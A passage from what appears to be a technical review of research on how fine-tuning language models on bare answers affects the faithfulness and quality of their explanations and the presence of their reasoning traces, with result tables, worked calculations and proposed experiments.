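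A simpler explanation for the late rise in the base model than a decision forming in the last steps is that the model may already have written its verdict, and the probe could be picking up that text. Mendi and Bent raise this problem for their probes of the model's stated reasons, and it also applies to probes of decisions. The early scores also depend on the type of input. They come from 196 short reconstructed contexts, whereas in full conversations the activations did contain a modest early signal of the decision. Even a strong signal would not prove that the model uses it.

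### Models that report what their choices depend on

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that fine-tuning does not generally make models' explanations less faithful. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini only on choices between two options, then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute of those options. The models' reports were moderately accurate, although the training data included neither explanations nor the weights.

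The training set had 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary agents, each of whom chose among one kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, was always shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each agent had five random weights *w*ᵢ between −100 and 100. With *o*ᵢ as the normalised value of attribute *i*, the agent chose the option with the higher total

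*w*₁*o*₁ + *w*₂*o*₂ + … + *w*₅*o*₅.

Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and walkability a weight of −40, and two condos are equal on every other attribute. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 72 − 20 = 52, and one with values of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 4 = 28, so he picks the first. The model receives only the two condos and the letter of the one he picked. Common sense doesn't help it guess the weights, because a weight can just as easily favour low ceilings as high ones.

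After training, the researchers gave each model 50 new choices per agent and estimated the weights it had learned from its decisions. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then asked each model for the weights in separate conversations, so that it could not work them out from its earlier choices.

The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, which had not learned the new preferences, correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Fine-tuning on choices therefore gave the models accurate information about their new preferences, which they could put into words.

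A correlation of 0.54 still allows serious mistakes. If the learned and reported weights followed bell curves centred on zero, they would have opposite signs about 32% of the time, and the model would report that an attribute counted for an option when it counted against it, or the reverse. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75.

This experiment has an advantage over cutting and filler tests, because the researchers knew from the model's choices what a correct report should contain. But it measures something narrower than the quality of a written argument. The model gives five numbers in a separate conversation, and those numbers play no part in the choice. A model could report these numbers accurately and still write a chain of thought that has no influence on its answers. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models examined their own workings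 or training on choices happened to teach them the correct report.

The result doesn't directly contradict the decline in Llama, since GPT-4o is much more capable than Llama-3-8B and the GPT models that Lobo and colleagues tested barely changed either. It also leaves open whether training on choices improved, harmed or didn't change the models' reports about preferences they already had. On choices that were not part of the fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with their actual weights at 0.46 and 0.40, but Plunkett and colleagues give no such figures for the models before fine-tuning.

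## Whether the model still writes its reasoning

Researchers can only cut or reword a chain of thought if the model has written one. Reasoning models should open every response with a trace, and Twist and colleagues counted how often they still did so after fine-tuning. On questions like those in training, two of the four models stopped producing usable traces altogether, even though their answers became more accurate.

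The four open models have 7 or 8 billion weights and were trained to reason in different ways. Qwen3-8B writes the whole trace, including the opening marker. With Olmo-3-7B, the chat template (the software that lays out a conversation as text for the model) inserts the opening marker, so the model's output starts inside the trace. Llama-R1-8B is a Llama model trained mainly on traces written by another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Nemotron-7B is a Qwen2.5 model that NVIDIA trained on examples of reasoning.

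The training set had 2,674 chemistry questions, each with an explanation and an answer but no trace. Twist and colleagues trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for each model for three passes through the data, or about 2,000 updates. Every 100 updates, they tested the model on 256 held-out chemistry questions, 256 GSM8K problems and 256 EvalPlus programming problems. They ran the main experiments twice with different random seeds and averaged the results.

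### Four outcomes for a trace

Software sorted each response into one of four groups:

- **Valid:** the trace is complete, non-empty and separable from the answer.
- **Empty:** the reasoning markers are there, with nothing between them.
- **Missing:** the software can't find a trace.
- **Truncated:** a trace begins but never properly ends, because the model either runs out of room or stops early.

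The researchers checked 100 outputs by hand and agreed with the software on all of them.

A truncated response has no answer that can be separated from the reasoning, so it scores zero. If *v*, *e* and *m* are the shares of valid, empty and missing traces, and *a*ᵥ, *a*ₑ and *a*ₘ are the accuracies within those groups, then

accuracy = *v* · *a*ᵥ + *e* · *a*ₑ + *m* · *a*ₘ.

Twist and colleagues report *a*ᵥ, the accuracy of responses with a valid trace, alongside overall accuracy. If *v* falls while *a*ᵥ stays high, the model writes valid traces less often but still answers accurately when it does. They treat this pattern as the sign of what they call reasoning-trace collapse.

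### Chemistry answers improved as the traces disappeared

A developer whose training data has no reasoning traces can put an empty reasoning block before each response or leave the reasoning markers out. Qwen3-8B's template inserts an empty block by default, and the other three models' templates leave the markers out. Twist and colleagues tried both formats on every model. The table shows percentages on the chemistry test before training and at the last checkpoint.

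| Model | Format of the training text | Accuracy | Valid traces | Other traces after training |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Empty block (default) | 28.9 → 54.1 | 73.0 → 0 | 100 empty |
| Qwen3-8B | No markers | 28.9 → 52.3 | 73.0 → 0 | 100 missing |
| Nemotron-7B | Empty block | 34.0 → 51.4 | 73.0 → 0 | 100 empty |
| Nemotron-7B | No markers (default) | 34.0 → 53.5 | 73.0 → 0 | 100 missing |
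| Llama-R1-8B | Empty block | 32.4 → 43.2 | 57.4 → 70.9 | 14.5 empty, 14.6 missing |
| Llama-R1-8B | No markers (default) | 32.4 → 54.5 | 57.4 → 0.2 | 99.8 missing |
| Olmo-3-7B | Empty block | 23.8 → 22.9 | 83.6 → 61.5 | 36.9 truncated, 1.6 empty |
| Olmo-3-7B | No markers (default) | 23.8 → 19.9 | 83.6 → 59.2 | 40.8 truncated |

Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B ended up producing no valid traces in either format. With its default format, only about 10% of Qwen3-8B's traces were valid after 400 updates, before the end of the first pass through the training questions. None were valid by update 700, early in the second pass.

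Whether Llama-R1-8B kept its traces or lost nearly all of them depended on the format of the training text. When the text included an empty block, the model produced more valid traces than before training. Its accuracy rose less with this format, however, so keeping the traces may have limited how much chemistry it learned.

Olmo-3-7B barely learned the task. Both changes in its accuracy are within the margin of error, which is about 6 points either way after training. In most of the failures, it started a reasoning trace but didn't finish it.

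The accuracy gains partly reflect the models' failure to finish some responses before training. Qwen3-8B originally left 27% of its chemistry traces unfinished and scored nothing on those questions. It got 39.6% of the others right. If it had done equally well on the unfinished questions, its starting accuracy would have been 39.6% instead of 28.9%, and its gain would have been 14.5 points instead of 25.2. The unfinished questions were probably harder than average, so the real improvement in its chemistry answers is likely between 14.5 and 25.2 points.

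Picking the checkpoint with the best chemistry accuracy generally wouldn't avoid the problem. Llama-R1-8B's best checkpoint in its default format reached 59.2% accuracy, but only 1.4% of its traces were valid. This approach would have helped much only for Olmo-3-7B, whose best checkpoint in its default format (29.3% accuracy) still had 79.3% valid traces.

### Why Qwen3-8B lost accuracy on GSM8K

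None of the training data was about school mathematics, but some models also wrote reasoning traces less often on GSM8K. The last column of this table shows accuracy among responses with a valid trace.

| Model | Format of the training text | Accuracy | Valid traces | Accuracy with a valid trace |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | Empty block (default) | 95.3 → 79.5 | 98.4 → 60.2 | 96.8 → 98.4 |
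| Qwen3-8B | No markers | 95.3 → 96.3 | 98.4 → 96.3 | 96.8 → 97.2 |
| Nemotron-7B | Empty block | 94.5 → 93.0 | 100 → 99.8 | 94.5 → 93.2 |
| Nemotron-7B | No markers (default) | 94.5 → 92.4 | 100 → 99.4 | 94.5 → 92.5 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Empty block | 85.9 → 70.1 | 93.8 → 100 | 89.2 → 70.1 |
| Llama-R1-8B | No markers (default) | 85.9 → 69.9 | 93.8 → 58.6 | 89.2 → 76.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Empty block | 96.5 → 74.8 | 99.6 → 79.7 | 96.9 → 93.9 |
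| Olmo-3-7B | No markers (default) | 96.5 → 41.4 | 99.6 → 44.9 | 96.9 → 92.2 |

Qwen3-8B in its default format best fits the pattern of collapse. It wrote a valid trace for 60.2% of the problems and got 98.4% of those right. It got about half of the remaining 39.8% right, for an overall accuracy of 79.5%.

Most of the apparent halving in accuracy came from truncated traces, not skipped ones. The 39.8% includes both. Truncated traces made up 18.2% of all responses and scored zero. The other 21.7% had an empty trace, so they must have supplied all of the 20.3 points. The model was therefore right on about 93% of the problems where it left the trace empty, nearly as often as when it wrote one.

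Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 15.8 points after training because more of its reasoning traces were cut off before they finished. The share of truncated traces rose from 1.6% to 18.2%, and this increase of 16.6 points is slightly larger than the drop in accuracy. Skipping the trace altogether lowered accuracy very little, although Twist and colleagues suggest that models may be forgetting to reason before they answer. The model may have skipped the trace mainly on easier problems, or done its working in the visible part of the response.

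Unfinished traces also explain nearly all of Olmo-3-7B's fall to 41.4%. Twist and colleagues examined one of the two runs to find out why the traces were unfinished. On chemistry, the model almost always reached the length limit of 32,768 tokens, which includes the prompt. On GSM8K, 55.1% of its traces were unfinished but only 0.4% of responses reached the limit, so the model was ending its responses partway through the trace.

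They don't explain these early endings. Olmo-3-7B may have learned to write an explanation, give an answer and stop. Because its template had already opened a trace, it may have written the whole solution inside the trace and never closed it. Software would then count a complete solution as truncated and mark it wrong. Training with an empty block, which includes a closing marker, reduced truncation on GSM8K to 19.9% in the same run. But training on another model's full traces, which also had closing markers, raised it to 78.9%. Reading a sample of the truncated responses would show whether they contain complete solutions.

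After training with an empty block, Llama-R1-8B still wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K problem, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 70.1%. Its accuracy was almost the same in the other format, where 41.4% of its traces were missing. Its reasoning had become less effective, as expected from drift, and counting traces alone would not have revealed this.

Drift is a poor explanation for Nemotron-7B's behavior, because the same fine-tuned weights produced no valid traces on chemistry but almost 100% on GSM8K. The model could still write traces but had stopped doing so on the kind of question it was trained on, which fits displacement or task inference. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly when its training text had no markers. When the training text included the empty block, it stopped writing valid traces on more kinds of questions, perhaps because this format trains the model to close the trace as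 soon as it opens it.

The models kept most of their traces on programming problems. The main exception was Llama-R1-8B in its default format, where the share of valid traces fell from 91.4% to 68.6%.

### Learning rate, model size and repeated runs

Twist and colleagues also tried half and twice their usual learning rate of 0.00001, with one run per setting. At the lower rate, models generally kept their traces longer but learned less chemistry. At the higher rate, they adapted more strongly and lost their traces faster. Qwen3-8B's chemistry traces disappeared quickly at all three rates, while Nemotron-7B kept its traces on the other two tests at every rate. A lower learning rate can delay the loss, but these runs don't show that models would keep their traces if they were trained until they had learned the task as well as at a higher rate.

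The larger Qwen3-14B also rapidly lost its valid traces on chemistry in both formats while its accuracy rose. This was a single run, and the model is still small by current standards. Traces also disappeared when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics or code, so the effect isn't specific to chemistry.

The main results were stable when repeated. For Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, the final share of valid traces differed by at most 6.6 points between the two seeds. Qwen3-8B's share fell by 34.0 points on a new sample of 256 GSM8K problems, compared with 38.3 on the original sample. For these models, the loss is too large and consistent to be explained by the choice of test questions. It is much less certain how common the loss is in other model families.

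### The traces that survived

Because a valid trace can still contain poor reasoning, Twist and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade 100 valid GSM8K traces from Qwen3-8B before training and 100 from after it. The judge assessed each step using the problem and the previous steps. It was not shown the stated final answer, so that an answer that looked right would not make it grade the reasoning more favourably.

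The judge rated 94% of the traces correct before training and 92% after. The share it rated incorrect rose from 2% to 5%, and it marked the rest as uncertain. This is good evidence against a dramatic decline in quality, but the samples are so small that the result is also consistent with a real fall of up to about 9 points.

The two samples may also differ in difficulty. Before training, the model wrote valid traces for nearly all the problems, so the first sample could include almost any of them. The second could include only the roughly 60% for which the model still wrote valid traces. This group was fairly stable. In one run, the final model gave a valid trace and a correct answer on 152 problems, about 147 of which were already in the group 400 updates earlier. If these problems are easier for the model, the audit would miss a decline on harder ones. Comparing traces for the same problems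 before and after training would avoid this.

### A missing trace may leave an explanation

Twist and colleagues' chemistry answers with explanations come from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026). A model trained on these answers could stop writing reasoning traces and still explain every choice in its visible response, as the training examples do.

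A student reading the reply might then lose nothing, and the explanation could still serve as a chain of thought. Twist and colleagues count traces but don't report how often the visible part of the reply contained an explanation or how good it was.

Their experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can move or remove the reasoning a model was built to write in a separate block, but it doesn't show that training on answers alone stops a model from explaining itself.

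### Counting traces after training on bare answers

In *GRADE*, Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to judge tutors' replies in conversations about mathematics. One task was to label whether the tutor had identified the student's mistake as "Yes", "No" or "To some extent". The table gives the macro-F1 scores for that task.

| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
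|---|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| After fine-tuning on labels | 0.72 | 0.22 |

With reasoning switched on, the fine-tuned model did far worse than the original. Bhalerao and colleagues inspected the outputs and found an empty reasoning chain followed by solutions to the mathematics problem instead of the label, so the model had apparently misinterpreted the task too. Scores on the other three tasks, which included judging whether the tutor gave useful guidance, also fell sharply, to between 0.24 and 0.29.

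The paper doesn't report how many outputs the researchers inspected or how many traces were empty. The cause of the drop became less clear when they added 1,000 synthetic examples to the training data and the score with reasoning on returned to 0.72. Those examples seem to have had labels but no written reasoning, so more of the same kind of training apparently raised the score. But the model also scored 0.72 with reasoning off, so it may have learned to give the label straight after an empty trace rather than to write out its reasoning again.

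Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical data without chains of thought. Its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its average response shrank 29%, from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. They interpret the shorter responses as a collapse in reasoning. The average could have fallen because the model wrote shorter traces every time, wrote none for some questions, or stopped in the middle, as Olmo-3-7B did on GSM8K. Stopping early would also explain the lower accuracy. The fine-tuning was ordinary SFT, the baseline that their own training method was meant to beat, although they did tune the baseline's settings.

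The only figures here on how often models write valid traces after training on bare answers come from a company blog post. In *Preserving the trace*, Li and Debnath (2026) fine-tuned three reasoning models on 900 GSM8K problems with answers but no working. The rate of valid traces fell from 99% or 100% to zero in all three. Accuracy on new GSM8K problems fell from 96.5% to 34.5% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from 90.5% to 67.0% for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 90.5% to 31.7% for gpt-oss-20b.

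Li and Debnath also trained the models to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Accuracy on new messages from the same categories rose by 10 to 24 points. In one training target for this task, three of the nine tokens formed the empty reasoning block, so the model was also learning to leave its trace empty. But two of the three models' templates don't insert this block, and those models stopped reasoning on GSM8K anyway.

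These results are more a lead for further research than settled evidence. Li and Debnath work for Crusoe, which sells the computing service they used to generate reasoning for their proposed remedies. The GSM8K test had only 200 problems. Li and Debnath also report that they retracted an earlier finding after discovering that it came from a difference in the amount of training data.

If the GSM8K figures hold up, they suggest that losing the trace does much more harm when the training responses contain no explanation. Qwen3-8B could skip its trace and still get about 93% of those problems right after training on explained chemistry answers, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 34.5% after training on bare numbers. The two experiments also differ in model size, subject and learning rate, which was ten times higher for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Researchers could isolate the effect of the missing explanations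 by training two copies of one model on the chemistry data, one with explanations and one without, then counting how often each copy writes a trace and how often it explains its answer in the visible reply.

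## Which task properties go with a larger decline

Villa-Arenas and colleagues report that explanation quality fell more on harder tasks, while Lobo and colleagues suggest that training on tasks that need little reasoning reduces faithfulness more. These claims appear to conflict, and neither has strong support. Somewhat better evidence supports Twist and colleagues' finding that a model loses its reasoning traces most on questions like those it was trained on.

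### Difficulty and judged quality

Villa-Arenas and colleagues measure a task's complexity by test accuracy, so AQuA-RAT and LogiQA count as the harder tasks. They plot the average score on each of their five criteria before and after fine-tuning and report a larger decline on these two datasets on every criterion.

Their net win rates don't show this pattern. LogiQA had the largest decline of the four datasets, but AQuA-RAT had the smallest. This table shows the steps for calculating the correlation between base accuracy and the size of the decline:

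| Dataset | Base accuracy (%) | Difference from mean (59.15) | Decline in net win rate (points) | Difference from mean (24.05) | Product of differences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AQuA-RAT | 47.1 | −12.05 | 15.6 | −8.45 | 101.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 76.4 | 17.25 | 26.4 | 2.35 | 40.5 |
| LogiQA | 41.4 | −17.75 | 30.9 | 6.85 | −121.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 71.7 | 12.55 | 23.3 | −0.75 | −9.4 |

The products add up to 11.4. The squared differences add up to 915.3 for accuracy and 124.4 for the decline, so

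*r* = 11.4 / √(915.3 × 124.4) ≈ 0.03.

If reasoning quality declined more on harder tasks, the correlation between accuracy and decline (*r*) would be clearly negative. Using accuracy after fine-tuning instead of before gives *r* = 0.07. Leaving out ties and measuring decline as the share of decided comparisons that the fine-tuned model lost gives *r* = 0.64, which points towards a larger decline on easier tasks.

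Four datasets are too few to settle the question. Without AQuA-RAT the correlation is −0.86, which would support the claim, and without LogiQA it is 0.99, which would contradict it. The two hard datasets had opposite results, so "hard" may be too broad a category to predict much.

### How average scores and win rates can disagree

The claim about difficulty rests on average scores, which can fall further on one dataset even if the model loses fewer comparisons there. Let *W* and *L* be the win and loss rates, *g* the average margin of a win and *h* the average margin of a loss. Because every explanation from one model meets every explanation from the other, the change in the average score is exactly

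*Wg* − *Lh*.

The fine-tuned models won 11.3% of comparisons on both AQuA-RAT and OpenBookQA, but lost 26.9% on AQuA-RAT and 34.6% on OpenBookQA. If the average win was the same size on both, the average score fell further on AQuA-RAT only if the average loss there was at least 29% larger than on OpenBookQA. For example, if wins averaged 0.4 points on both, and losses averaged 0.9 on AQuA-RAT and 0.6 on OpenBookQA, the average score would fall by 0.20 on AQuA-RAT and 0.16 on OpenBookQA.

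Explanations for the algebra problems in AQuA-RAT may have got worse less often, but by a larger amount when they did. Two solutions that use the same method will often get the same grade, but one that goes wrong halfway can lose points for accuracy, coherence and depth at once.

The judge's uneven scoring scale could also make the decline on hard tasks look larger, because a drop from "satisfactory" lowers the score by two points out of 5, while a drop from "excellent" lowers it by one. Suppose fine-tuning gives every verdict a 30% chance of dropping one step. If the base model's verdicts are 70% "excellent" and 30% "satisfactory", the expected fall is 0.39 points. If those shares are reversed, it is 0.51 points, even though the chance of a drop is the same. Win rates depend much less on the size of each step, which may be why the pattern doesn't appear in them.

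The same problem affects the claim of Villa-Arenas and colleagues that scores fell most on the criteria where the base model had scored lowest. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because a criterion that scored low through bad luck should tend to score higher the next time. But the base model probably also scored lower on harder tasks, so the two trends may be the same pattern. Reporting how often verdicts dropped a step from each starting verdict would show whether weak explanations are more likely to get worse.

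### What else could explain the AQuA-RAT result

AQuA-RAT had the most ties, at 62% of comparisons. The judge may have missed real differences between solutions, since it had to check the algebra without an answer key. Later in their experiment, Villa-Arenas and colleagues sampled four answers to each training question from the fine-tuned model. They classed at least 1,196 of the 5,000 AQuA-RAT questions (24%) as having both right and wrong answers, compared with 176 of the 3,432 OpenBookQA questions they used (5%). A judge that reliably noticed wrong answers should therefore have given fewer ties on AQuA-RAT than on OpenBookQA.

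Accuracy also barely changed on AQuA-RAT, which might mean that training altered the model less. But on the other datasets, larger accuracy gains didn't go with larger declines. OpenBookQA had by far the largest gain, 15.7 points, and the second-smallest decline.

The amount of training is harder to compare, because the paper gives the number of fine-tuning examples only for AQuA-RAT. A rough guide for the others is the number of questions in the later stage, which was 766 for ARC-Challenge, 2,905 for AQuA-RAT, 3,432 for OpenBookQA and 4,658 for LogiQA. The decline rises with this number across AQuA-RAT, OpenBookQA and LogiQA, but ARC-Challenge had the fewest questions and the second-largest decline. These counts leave out questions without a usable pair of explanations, so they can't replace the real training sizes.

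AQuA-RAT's accuracy figures also have margins of error of almost 3 points either way, compared with about 1 for the others. Its net win rate is probably the least certain of the four too.

### Training on tasks that need little reasoning

Lobo and colleagues attribute Llama's loss of faithfulness after training on MedQA and CosmosQA to the simpler reasoning in those datasets, but they don't measure how much reasoning each dataset needs. One rough measure is how much the base model's accuracy changes when it reasons before answering. The table compares this change with the training settings and with how much fine-tuning lowers the accuracy of answers given after reasoning, averaged over the four test sets.

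| Fine-tuned on | Effect of reasoning on base accuracy (points) | Average loss after fine-tuning (points) | Training questions | Updates | Learning rate | Target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| CosmosQA | −5.8 | 29.2 | 23,000 | 23,000 | 0.00001 | Answer |
| MedQA | +11.2 | 9.4 | 10,178 | 10,178 | 0.0001 | Answer |
| GSM8K | +29.5 | 8.1 | 6,470 | 3,235 | 0.000005 | Worked steps and answer |

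In the table, the decline was largest after training on the datasets where reasoning helped the base model least, which fits the hypothesis, but it also grew with the number of questions and updates. GSM8K had the fewest updates, the lowest learning rate and the only targets with worked steps, so any of these could explain why the model declined less after training on it.

The order also changes with the rank of the adapter. These figures are for rank 16, but at ranks 8 and 32 training on GSM8K did more damage than training on MedQA. Training on CosmosQA did the most damage at all three ranks, possibly because the task requires little reasoning or because the run was the longest.

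It is also odd that Lobo and colleagues call MedQA a non-reasoning dataset. Its questions often require weighing a patient's symptoms and history against several possible diagnoses, and reasoning raised the base model's accuracy on it by 11 points.

### Why the two claims don't contradict each other

A task can be hard without needing many steps. A question about a rare drug may depend on a single fact that the model doesn't know, while a school mathematics problem may take four easy steps. GSM8K is fairly easy judging by accuracy, since the base Llama model got 80.2% right with reasoning, but reasoning helps more on it than on the other two training sets.

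The claims also concern different measures. Villa-Arenas and colleagues studied how good an explanation looks to a judge, while Lobo and colleagues studied whether altering the reasoning changes the answer. An adapter trained on easy questions could leave a model with fluent explanations that have little influence on its answers, and one trained on hard questions could leave it with poor explanations that still influence them.

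Finally, Villa-Arenas and colleagues tested each model on the dataset it was trained on, so changing the dataset changed both the training and the test. Lobo and colleagues instead tested every model on the same four datasets, and their hypothesis is only about the training data.

In the accuracy results, test difficulty seems to matter for one fine-tuned version but not the other. MedQA was the hardest test for the base model when it reasoned (64.2%), and MedMCQA was the easiest (85.2%). The version fine-tuned on CosmosQA lost 48.2 points on MedQA and 23.0 on MedMCQA. The version fine-tuned on MedQA lost only 6.8 points on MedQA, perhaps because it was fine-tuned on questions from the same exams. Its largest loss, 15.6 points, was on CosmosQA.

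### Closeness to the training questions

The table shows how far the rate of valid traces fell on each test after Twist and colleagues trained their models on chemistry.

| Model and format of the training text | Chemistry | GSM8K | EvalPlus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, empty block | 73.0 | 38.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, no markers | 73.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron-7B, empty block | 73.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
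| Nemotron-7B, no markers | 73.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Llama-R1-8B, empty block | −13.5 (rose) | −6.2 (rose) | −1.8 (rose) |
| Llama-R1-8B, no markers | 57.2 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B, empty block | 22.1 | 19.9 | 10.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, no markers | 24.4 | 54.7 | 1.9 |

In six of the eight rows, the largest fall was on chemistry. This could be because the models had trained on chemistry or because it was the hardest test, with starting accuracies of 24% to 34%. Difficulty doesn't explain the results on the other two tests well. Every model scored lower on the programming problems than on GSM8K, but where the falls on these two tests differed by more than a few points, the larger fall was on GSM8K.

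Twist and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems from OrcaMath and on programming exercises from SelfOSS. They used 2,674 examples from each, the same number as in the chemistry data, and ran each experiment once.

After training on OrcaMath with an empty reasoning block, the model rapidly stopped writing valid traces on GSM8K. GSM8K was its easiest test before training, with 95.3% accuracy, so traces can disappear even on easy tasks. After training on SelfOSS, the clearest loss was on the programming problems, which had kept nearly all their traces after chemistry training. The main loss shifted with the training domain, which is good evidence that a task's closeness to the training domain matters in this model.

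OrcaMath training also removed the traces on chemistry but left many more on programming, so subject alone doesn't explain the results. The chemistry prompts may look more like the mathematics prompts to the model because both ask for a final answer in a box, while the programming prompts ask for a Python function. Similarity in question format may therefore matter as much as similarity in subject, which fits both displacement and task inference.

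Olmo-3-7B is an exception. When its training text had no markers, it lost more than twice as many traces on GSM8K as on chemistry. Most of the lost GSM8K traces ended early, so the loss may have had a different cause.

Accuracy after reasoning follows a different pattern. The Llama model fine-tuned on CosmosQA lost 16.0 points on that dataset, less than on any of the other three tests. This is partly because training improved its knowledge of the task, raising its accuracy when answering directly by 6.4 points. Even after allowing for this gain, asking the model to reason did less additional harm on CosmosQA than on MedQA. Fine-tuning may make a model stop writing out its reasoning mainly on familiar questions, while reducing its accuracy after reasoning more on unfamiliar ones.

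### Effects of the model and the training settings

Differences between models are at least as large as these differences between tasks, so a ranking of tasks based on one model may not hold for another. Llama-R1-8B produced more valid traces after fine-tuning on the same chemistry data, in the same format, that eliminated them in two other models. GPT-4 hardly changed when fine-tuned on the training sets that harmed Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

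The studies differ in how well they controlled training settings. Villa-Arenas and colleagues used the same learning rate, adapter rank and batch size for all four datasets, so mainly the data and the length of training varied. Twist and colleagues also matched the number of examples when they varied the subject matter. Lobo and colleagues used a different learning rate and amount of training for each dataset, so their hypothesis is the hardest of the three to assess.

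*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) supports the idea that tasks differ in how much they depend on written reasoning, but it measures task performance instead of the quality of explanations. It trained a model with 1 billion parameters to analyse arguments. The model detected claims with 93.5% accuracy when its training data included chains of thought, and its accuracy dropped severely when the data didn't. It classified types of evidence about equally well either way. The paper suggests that classifying evidence relies more on learned templates than on several steps of inference. But it infers this from the result, so the same result can't show that a task's need for reasoning predicts how much performance will decline.

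*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that chain-of-thought length affects performance more than problem difficulty does. The finding concerns training with written reasoning, but it is another reason to vary the number of steps and the difficulty separately.

### What a proper test would vary

Logic problems let researchers control the number of reasoning steps. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on problems from two logic datasets, FLD and ProntoQA, and grouped test results by the number of steps each problem required. Accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, although fine-tuning helped even on problems that needed more steps than any in the training data. A similar test could fine-tune a model on answers alone and measure its explanations at each number of steps.

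To separate the effect of the number of steps from that of difficulty, researchers could write four sets of questions, combining either one step or several with either common or obscure facts. They could adjust the questions until the base model was about equally accurate on the single-step obscure set and the multi-step common set. Those two sets would then differ in the number of steps but not in difficulty as Villa-Arenas and colleagues define it.

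The researchers would train a separate adapter on each set, keeping the number of questions, target length, learning rate and number of updates the same. They would then test every adapter on all four sets. If difficult questions are more vulnerable, every adapter should cause the largest decline on the sets where the base model was least accurate. If training on simple tasks causes the decline, the two adapters trained on single-step tasks should cause larger declines than the other two on every test set. If similarity between the training and test questions matters most, each adapter should cause the largest decline on its own set.

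Each of the 16 combinations would need several training runs and more than one measure. Average scores would show how much explanations got worse, and win rates would show how often. Cutting the reasoning would test faithfulness, with filler of the same length as a control. Repeating the experiment with a much larger model would show whether the same task properties matter when a model has more spare capacity.

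## Experiments that protect or reward explanation during training

If answer-only training harms explanation through drift, displacement or task inference, changing the training should reduce the harm, and the changes that work should help identify the cause. Three groups have tried such changes without using human-written explanations. Villa-Arenas and colleagues recovered most of the lost explanation quality, at least according to a judge model's grades. Twist and colleagues preserved most reasoning traces in two of their four models by leaving a few tokens out of the loss. Mendi and Bent also preserved the traces, but the decisions that followed them did not improve.

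### Choosing between a model's own explanations

Villa-Arenas and colleagues took each answer-only model and sampled four replies to every training question, each with an explanation followed by a choice. The base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, graded the explanations on the five criteria described earlier. For each question, the researchers then picked a winning explanation *e*₊ and a losing one *e*₋, and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). For a question *x*, the DPO loss is

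−log *σ*( *β* [ log( *π*(*e*₊ | *x*) / *π*₀(*e*₊ | *x*) ) − log( *π*(*e*₋ | *x*) / *π*₀(*e*₋ | *x*) ) ] ),

where *π*₀ is the model at the start of this stage, *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and *β* is a constant, here 0.1. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. If training makes the winner e² (about 7) times as likely and the loser e³ (about 20) times less likely, the square bracket equals 5 and the loss falls to 0.47. Unlike the answer-only loss, this one depends on every word of both explanations.

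The simplest way to pick the pairs is plain ranking, which marks the explanation with the highest grade as preferred and a random one of the others as rejected. The researchers compared this with their own "anchored" method, which also checks the model's four choices against the correct answer.

When all four choices are right, the anchored method works much like plain ranking. Suppose all four replies to the spoon question choose the spoon, and their explanations score 4.0, 3.6, 3.6 and 3.2. The explanation that scored 4.0 is the winner, and the loser is one of the other three. The paper's text allows any of them to be the loser, but its pseudocode allows only the lowest-scoring one.

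When the choices are mixed, the winner must have led to the right answer and the loser to a wrong one. Suppose two replies choose the spoon, which is right, with scores of 3.6 and 3.2, and two choose the cotton hat, with scores of 3.8 and 3.0. Plain ranking would train the model towards the 3.8 argument for the hat. The anchored method picks the 3.6 argument for the spoon as the winner and the 3.0 argument for the hat as the loser. It leaves out the 3.8 argument because a loser must score lower than the winner, so the model never learns to avoid the wrong arguments that the judge scores highest.

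When all four replies choose the wrong answer, none is worth imitating. If they all pick the hat, for example, plain ranking still rewards the best argument for the hat. The anchored method instead tells the base model that the correct answer is the spoon and asks for a concise, truthful argument for it. It then uses that argument as the preferred response, without grading it, and one of the four arguments for the hat as the rejected response.

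### How much quality the preference training recovered

The table compares both methods with the answer-only models they started from. Net win rates are measured against the base model, in points. The last column shows the share of anchored pairs that came from mixed or always-wrong questions.

| Dataset | Net win rate, answer-only | Plain ranking | Anchored | Accuracy (%), answer-only | Plain ranking | Anchored | Mixed or always wrong (%) |
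|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AQuA-RAT | −15.6 | −13.9 | −4.1 | 47.7 | 48.3 | 51.1 | 65.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | −26.4 | −3.2 | +3.3 | 81.0 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 15.8 |
| LogiQA | −30.9 | −5.9 | +6.9 | 45.2 | 46.0 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| OpenBookQA | −23.3 | −9.1 | −7.0 | 87.4 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 7.4 |

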